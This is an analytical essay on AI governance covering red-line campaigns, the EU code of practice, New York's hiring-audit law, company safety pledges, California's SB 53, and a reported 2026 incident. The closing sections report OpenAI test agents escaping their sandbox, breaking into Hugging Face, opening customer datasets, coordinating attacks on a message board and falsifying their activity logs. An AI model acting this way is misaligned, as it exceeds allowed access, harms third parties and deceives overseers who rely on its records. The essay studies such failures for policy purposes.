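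Suppose a law bans any model with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. An expert who puts the chance at 10% for a particular model would ban it, and one who puts it at 0.1% would approve it, although both apply the same published limit. Agreement on a number is much more useful when it limits something evaluators can count, such as how often a model reveals private data.

People can also endorse a criterion without accepting a verdict under it. Germany and France had both accepted the EU's 3% deficit limit before they broke it and escaped punishment. A developer that favours independent audits may object to an audit that delays one of its products. Researchers would learn more by showing people a model's actual test results, including awkward ones like METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, and asking whether the model had crossed a limit they had already endorsed. They could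 tell only half the respondents who made the model, to see whether that changed their verdict. Neither of Schuett's surveys did this.

### A call for red lines that named none

On 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. The signatories included former heads of state, Nobel laureates and leading AI scientists, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*. Their statement described several dangers, including loss of human control, but did not specify any red lines. The organisers listed possible examples separately, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

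One of the organisers later explained in an online discussion why they had left the lines out. The organiser said that the exact wording was delicate and should come from a dedicated negotiation. Even the core team was unsure about it, and thought some versions would do more harm than good. The organiser also said that including a specific line would probably have made the whole project fail.

A critic replied that people might have signed with very different policies in mind. The campaign's definition of a red line was so broad that it would also cover a ban on AI systems that took water from communities with shortages. The organiser answered that a line can be somewhat arbitrary and still work. Safety limits for aircraft and nuclear plants allow a particular chance of catastrophe per year, such as 1 in 10,000, and a limit ten times higher or lower could have served the same purpose. A treaty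 could state the prohibition, and a technical body could define and update the tests.

The organiser's point fits the theory of focal points, but it shows only that an arbitrary line would be useful once governments had chosen it. The signatures are good evidence that eminent people want limits on AI, but very weak evidence that they agree on any particular limit. If the organisers were right that one specific line would have made the project fail, the signatories agreed on fairly little.

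The campaign then looked for specific red lines. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London for a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the law. They included staff from AI companies and government safety institutes. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* lists the red lines they discussed in seven areas, from weapons to children's safety, and cautions that these "do not represent full consensus among participants".

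Some of their proposals were specific, such as a ban on models that update their own weights (the numbers a model learns in training) while in use, which would give inspectors something definite to look for. A ban on "superhuman persuasion" would be much harder to apply, because somebody would have to decide when a system threatened the autonomy of a large proportion of its users. Participants disagreed about what counts as "material" manipulation. They also noted that developers already use AI to improve AI, so any limit on self-improvement would be contentious. For AI weapons, inspectors would struggle to tell whether a human was making a decision or just approving the machine's suggestions.

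As in the 2023 survey, participants agreed more easily on a practice than on a limit. There was strong consensus that evaluators fully independent of the industry should test models before release. However, The Future Society, which wrote the summary, had also helped launch the red-lines campaign, and outsiders have no transcript they could use to check how strong the consensus was.

### Agreeing before a crisis

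In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments will sign a binding agreement under present conditions. The United States sees little reason to constrain its own industry by treaty, and China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging, so they think governments should draft treaties with agreed red lines now and keep them ready.

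Their precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. A US-led draft existed for years before enough governments were willing to adopt it. A ban on AI help with biological weapons could also be drafted years before enough governments are willing to adopt it. Under such a ban, a breach might trigger a duty to report the threat to other governments.

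Governments have good reason to agree on what counts as a breach before one occurs, because after a disaster each would be tempted to choose a definition that condemned a rival's company and excused its own. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that disputes about the origins of COVID-19 helped prevent a coordinated response, whereas the 2008 financial crisis led to new banking rules because it hurt all the major powers and because institutions capable of acting already existed.

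But under the proposal, a draft makes negotiation easier mainly by letting governments postpone the hardest questions, those of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty, until the treaty is about to take effect, which may be in the middle of the crisis. Hydrofluorocarbons are also easier to regulate than AI behaviour, because officials can identify and weigh the gases. A draft written in 2026 might define dangerous help in terms of models that nobody uses by the time the crisis comes.

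### Europe's code of practice

The most detailed agreement so far is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2024. About 1,000 participants commented, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Developers also had separate workshops with the drafters, and some campaigners complained that this gave the companies privileged access. After three drafts, the European Commission published the final version in July 2025, two months late.

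By the start of August, more than two dozen companies had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. None of the leading Chinese developers had signed.

The Act applied to the companies whether or not they signed the code, and signing gave them a simpler way to show that they complied, so they did not sign simply because they agreed with the code. Still, competitors accepted common procedures for testing, incident reporting and outside evaluation, which is much more than the red-lines campaign achieved.

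The code's safety chapter sets no common limit on risk. It requires each developer to define measurable tiers of risk, say which risks it will accept, and justify its choice to regulators. Two developers could draw the line in different places and both follow the code. The drafters may have had no better option, given how little experts agree about numbers, but the result is that companies write the first version of the criteria regulators will use to judge them.

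### Who should set the criteria

Elected legislatures have the best claim to decide how much harm the public should tolerate, because citizens can vote them out, but they are weak on technical knowledge. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that thresholds based on a model's characteristics did not cover the first "reasoning" models, although these were plainly among the most advanced. Developers had made them more capable through extra training after the main training run.

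Legislatures often leave the details to technical standards bodies. In the EU, the Commission can ask these bodies for detailed standards, and the law treats companies that follow them as compliant. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that this provides the technical knowledge legislatures lack but creates a democratic problem, because industry organisations end up making value judgments. For instance, specialists can measure how often a hiring system rejects women and men, but they have no special authority to decide what difference in rejection rates is fair.

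Hadfield and Clark propose that a government set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators to achieve it. Every company would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch to another. The regulators would compete on cost and convenience, and would lose their licences if they missed the government's targets. The government could then oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. When they published the proposal, Hadfield had a position at OpenAI and Clark worked at Anthropic, both of which it would regulate.

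They warn that private regulators might help their customers cheat, and that governments might fail to supervise the regulators. Before the 2008 crisis, credit rating agencies faced no formal government oversight and little liability for their mistakes. US aviation officials had too little money to oversee Boeing properly before two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed. The Gujarat trial gives another reason to worry, since auditors there reported far more honestly once plants could no longer choose them.

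The threat of losing a licence is supposed to prevent this, but it depends on the government being able to observe outcomes. Suppose a lax regulator allows a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe each year and a strict one allows 0.1%. After five years, the lax regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record and the strict one 99.5%, so the government would probably learn nothing from their results. Competition would also be weak if only two or three companies built a type of AI, as Hadfield and Clark acknowledge. Their scheme looks better suited to self-driving cars or bank lending than to the most advanced general-purpose models.

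Ball would make private oversight voluntary. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care, and victims could not sue a certified developer over harm caused by its customers' misuse. He compares this to phone fraud, where victims can't sue the phone company. Without such a scheme, he argues, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first real standards, in whatever order the lawsuits arrived.

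Courts seem poorly suited to setting technical criteria from scratch, but protecting certified developers from lawsuits has a drawback. Developers most at risk of being sued would gain the most from a certificate, and if the certifier were lenient, the public would lose both the oversight and the right to sue. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient, and their success would depend largely on whether the government was prepared to withdraw a certifier's authority.

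Developers can argue that they should write the criteria because they know the most. Wilkinson and colleagues agree that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* objects that companies' frameworks differ in scope, use unclear methods and lack real external accountability. Some participants in the Athens session thought regulators should still begin by measuring whether companies follow these frameworks, because companies would find it hard to argue that their own promises are unworkable.

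The developers' knowledge is a good reason to make them supply evidence and comment on draft tests, but not to let them choose the limit. An engineer at OpenAI may know better than anyone how often a model fails, but has no special insight into how many failures the public should accept.

The two questions will sometimes be hard to separate. A rule like METR's for counting attempts that involve cheating could decide whether a model passes, but it looks like a technical detail, and a legislature would need its own experts to notice its effect.

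## Counts of compliance with AI rules and promises

Once a city or company publishes a criterion, researchers can count who meets it. New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, has been in force longer than most AI rules. The city council passed it in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023.

### Bias audits in New York

According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) discuss the law's main measure, the impact ratio, in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. The ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the selection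 rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 only requires employers to follow a process and sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 can comply by publishing that figure, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

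Auditors also have a lot of freedom in how they produce the figure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave them to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can leave out data from certain periods if it discloses the omission.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required audits and notices to candidates. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

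The count can't establish that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that a tool qualifies if its output is the only factor in a decision, the most important factor, or a reason to override other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. An employer that has a recruiter read every application might conclude that it doesn't need an audit, and outsiders couldn't check.

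An employer that hasn't posted an audit may be breaking the law, using a tool the law doesn't cover, or using no tool. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. The share of covered employers that met the audit-posting requirement could be anywhere from under 5%, if the law covered all 391 employers, to 100%, if it covered only the 18 that posted audits.

The same discretion may affect which audits the public sees. Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most hiring tools treat groups fairly evenly, or perhaps employers with worse results decided that the law didn't apply to them. Some employers may have stopped using a biased tool, which would be a success for the law but wouldn't show up in a count of posted audits.

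### What the city's enforcers missed

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department received only two complaints in those two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by a technology vendor. That count may understate how many people had a problem. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls went to the wrong place, and job applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if the employer never tells them it exists.

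According to the vendor's post, the department also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. If these were all real breaches, the department detected at most about 6% of them. To meet the deterrence condition, a fine would then have to be at least 17 times the cost of compliance, even if the department punished every breach it found and never punished anyone by mistake.

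DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says the department has agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. If it adopts them, the number of recorded breaches could rise sharply even if no employer behaves worse.

### Promises to the White House

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They answered the questions using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024.

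On average, the companies scored 53%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. Two researchers, working separately, each scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments, which included a promise to protect children without saying how. Meta got the point for working with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

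A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company that guarded its model weights well but said nothing about it would have scored the same as one that left them unprotected.

On watermarking, by contrast, companies that made no audio or image models automatically got full marks. This helped raise the average to 92%. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was 84%.

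One company's score can also change an average noticeably. The paper gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in its summary and 23% in its results. The figures differ because Palantir, a data analysis company, scores zero in the summary and full marks in the detailed table. Both figures are low, but a regulator with a pass mark of 20% would need to know which one was right.

The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed two months later scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better. If so, some of the high scores may be for things the companies would have done anyway.

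### Safety frameworks promised at Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. It is easier to check whether a company has published a framework than whether it has advanced privacy or protected children. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, covers nine companies, seven of which made this promise. Five of the seven had published a framework by June 2026.

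| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu.ai | No | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |

Neither of the two companies that hadn't signed had published a framework. This is weak evidence that signing made a difference, because all five frameworks would come from signatories one time in six even if signing and publishing were unrelated. Companies that already planned to publish a framework were probably also more willing to promise one.

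Publishing a framework can mean little on its own. xAI published one and scored only slightly better than Z.ai, which didn't. Reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. They gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for having safety teams, so Z.ai, which hadn't kept its promise, got the same grade as Alibaba, which had never made one.

### Transparency scores

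The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, from the data they use for training to how people use the finished model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average of just under 41 points. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024.

The sharp fall in 2025 coincided with changes in method. The researchers rewrote many of the questions and scored several new companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. In 2024 every company submitted a report about itself, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information for six companies.

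Comparing the same companies over time removes one of these problems. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six. New questions could easily explain the small losses, but probably not all of the large ones. Some disclosures definitely stopped. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

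IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. These scores measure disclosure, so IBM's models could still be less safe than those of a more secretive company. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

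They also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model, so outsiders can't check for leaked answers like those in SWE-bench Verified.

### Grades for safety

The *AI Safety Index* relies more on judgement. Seven experts read evidence on 37 indicators and graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. They could decide how much weight to give each indicator, and not every expert graded every area. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

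The previous edition came out in December 2025, and Cumming (2025) announced its grades for eight companies in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Since then, Meta's grade has risen, the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen, and the other three have stayed the same.

This suggests safety practices got worse, but some of the change may come from the grading. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and the report gives it a C in one place and a C+ in another. The institute also added indicators for military work and major safety incidents, and one new expert joined the panel. xAI didn't answer the institute's survey this time, so the experts had less information about it.

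The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it depends on what companies choose to disclose and must assume their official reports are truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

Some indicators also reflect the institute's own aims. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another records whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. A company could have good safeguards and still reject the proposed ban.

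The index's simpler findings don't depend on how anyone weights the indicators. None of the nine companies had run a trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Even these counts are weak evidence of how companies behave. The reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, for example, but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

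### A promise its author could rewrite

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development as they approached dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable alternative.

Anthropic made the best-known pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first frontier AI framework. The policy specified the safeguards that models would need as they became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models outgrew the safeguards.

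Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. It kept the safeguards already in place but turned some stronger ones into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised to publish nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks.

Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

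Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company argued that pausing alone would let less responsible developers take the lead. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences would be so expensive.

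Critics objected that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was firm. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get that impression, but said the company had always been able to revise the policy. A critic replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong said Anthropic employees had called the policy binding more than a dozen times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments.

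The pledge had been weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. They came to see the new policy more favourably because they prefer openness about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

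Anthropic's difficulty with its thresholds is good evidence that agreeing on a criterion in advance doesn't ensure that anyone can apply it. But critics of the change are right that if a company can remove a limit when it becomes inconvenient, customers and officials can't rely on that limit to decide when to act.

Smaller revisions can make compliance look better without any change in conduct. In the version history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed tests. The longer interval may be sensible, but a researcher counting missed deadlines would find fewer even if the company tested its models less often.

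A company can remove a threshold in the same way. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold of being able to do an entry-level AI researcher's work, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. By then, Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same concerns.

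Revisions can also strengthen a policy. In April 2026, Anthropic allowed the trust that helps oversee it to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to help choose the reviewers. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but the developers still write those frameworks.

### Whether a rule changed anything

None of these counts shows what companies would have done without the rule or promise. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the commitments, and only after they signed, so the average score of 53% can't show whether the commitments changed anything. They recommend that companies report within six months what they have done to keep a promise, and whether they would have done it anyway.

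A regulator could get better evidence by introducing a duty in stages. For example, New York could have randomly chosen which employers had to publish audits in the first year, then compared how those employers and the rest treated applicants. It would have needed data from both groups, and it would have had to decide which tools the law covered instead of leaving that to the employers.

The transparency index provides some evidence that asking companies for information can change what they publish. When the researchers asked for reports in 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. There was no comparison group, but the companies prepared the reports at the researchers' request, so much of this information would probably have stayed private otherwise. The new disclosures don't establish that any company made its models safer.

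The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) goes beyond published audits by requiring a study of how algorithmic tools, including those covered by Local Law 144, affect employees.

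## The first cases under AI laws and published thresholds

Since 2025, several governments have begun turning developers' safety promises into legal duties. The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In September 2026, six technology executives signed a voluntary AI safety accord at the White House.

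| Rules | Who writes the criteria | Who measures compliance | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Each developer, in its own framework | The developer | The framework and a report on each new model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Each developer | The developer | The developer's safety protocols |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Each developer | The developer, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The developer's safety protocols |
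| EU AI Act | Each developer, guided by the code of practice | The developer, though the European Commission can test models itself | A summary of the training data |
| White House accord | The companies and the White House, as broad principles | The companies, with an outside auditor | Whatever the companies choose |

Penalties for a breach vary much more. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to CCIA, a trade association for technology companies. New York's law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeats, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Breaking the White House accord carries no legal penalty. No authority appears to have fined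 a developer publicly under any of these rules by the end of November 2026.

By the deterrence condition, SB 53's cap is too low to enforce costly safeguards unless a court counts many violations.

SB 53 also leaves most of a framework's content to the developer. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) summarises the topics that a framework must cover, including outside assessments, the security of unreleased models and incident response. But according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

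*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence. Governments that write detailed rules too early may lock in ineffective ones, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives public bodies a role in verifying the companies' claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

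Both arguments are reasonable, but they depend on verification, and for now the state laws leave most of the measuring to developers. Few people are qualified to help, and they move between employers. Contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a promise

In early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the company's first model with a "high" rating for cybersecurity risk, meaning it might help people do serious damage. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the company's own framework required. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so releasing the model without those safeguards would have broken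 the law.

The disputed safeguards protect against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with a high cybersecurity rating (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI said they were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have that ability.

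OpenAI was therefore in breach if the Midas Project had read the framework correctly, however little autonomy the model had. If OpenAI's reading was correct, its compliance depended on its tests of the model's autonomy.

OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release. That would have been fairly easy, since SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

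Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. A regulator could treat unclear frameworks the same way. Otherwise, developers would benefit from vague promises, which are harder to break. The risk of this approach is that developers would promise less.

OpenAI assessed the model using indirect tests and the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group, and said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This makes the indirect tests a weak basis for leaving safeguards out, though it doesn't prove that the new model met OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy.

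California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, enforces SB 53. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced a finding since.

Publishing the framework clearly helped a small group with no access to OpenAI's systems notice a possible breach within days by comparing public documents. It remained only a possible breach because nobody with authority said publicly what the framework meant. The only visible consequence was bad publicity.

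### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had turned off the filters that normally block such work. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to have no internet access. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents exploited an unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to outside software libraries.

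Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It announced the breach on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. They found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, apparently because the names suggested a connection to the test.

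OpenAI gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, access to investigate. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents also falsified parts of their activity logs. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

A regulator that relied on an agent's own records could have missed the breach, because the logs were falsified. METR's inquiry was also narrower than a regulator would want. OpenAI limited it to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards or its response had worked. Their report could therefore explain a great deal about the agents, but not whether managers should have stopped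 the tests earlier.

### Why the law did not require a report

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, the deputy director of the office's homeland security division said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold".

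The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model sounds like what happened, but it counts only if somebody dies or is injured. The same limit applies to the theft of a model. A third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that only the fourth requires no actual harm. It requires that a model deceive its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and that the incident show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

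Arnold and Llerena think the breach may have met some of these conditions, but doubt that it met them all. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but somebody would have to decide whether that was deception or a determined effort to complete the task. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to see whether the agents would attack a real company. KQED reads the law's exception for tests more broadly, as covering this kind of evaluation. The increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to show, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

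Requiring every condition at once makes a report much less likely. If a lawyer thinks each of the three has an independent 60% chance of being met, the chance that the developer must report is only 22%. Checking the conditions also requires information that investigators usually get only after someone reports an incident. Arnold and Llerena would prefer a duty to report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields and security failures, even before any harm occurs.

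A broader reporting duty would bring in many minor incidents, and a state office with few AI specialists could struggle to find the serious ones. Arnold and Llerena would reduce the burden by letting companies combine less urgent incidents in periodic reports. They also warn that existing laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Officials reading a report on the Hugging Face breach would therefore have learned that something serious had happened, but not whether the sandbox was badly built or why nobody had stopped the agents.

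SB 53 might have brought the problem to officials' attention in another way. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. They help only if the developer has recognised the risk, and they are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone raised a concern. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

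Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener has an interest in defending his own bill, and a yearly audit might not have found the unknown flaw that let the agents out. But auditors could have asked what OpenAI's staff did when they saw strange traffic in May, a question METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine.

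### OpenAI's proposal to widen SB 53

In August 2026, OpenAI called for California to strengthen the law, a year after lobbying against it. The proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information". OpenAI also wanted stronger protections against models bypassing a developer's own security.

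The Hugging Face breach would clearly fit this description. But a break-in at a company where the agent found nothing confidential might not, because both conditions must apply. The state would also learn little from monitoring unless developers had to report what they found.

Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, argued that the new duties could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the safeguards might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). His concern is limited for now because SB 53's framework requirements apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, but it would become more serious if legislators lowered that limit.

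### The state's lawsuit

OpenAI may face consequences under much older laws. Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and violated California's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

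The state argues that unsafe testing exposes the public to harm that outweighs the testing's social value. A judge would have to weigh the two after the event, without a published limit on how often an agent may escape. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing. Judging that claim is closer to measuring compliance, because a court can compare a company's statements with its records.

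The suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation proven at trial, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The two named defendants are both OpenAI organisations. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted 80 violations, or $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face.

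The smaller amount is less than OpenAI was spending each day to find out what its agents had done. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that by the end of September the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of training and test data. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or one to give up profits, could therefore matter far more than the penalties. The state is seeking both, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

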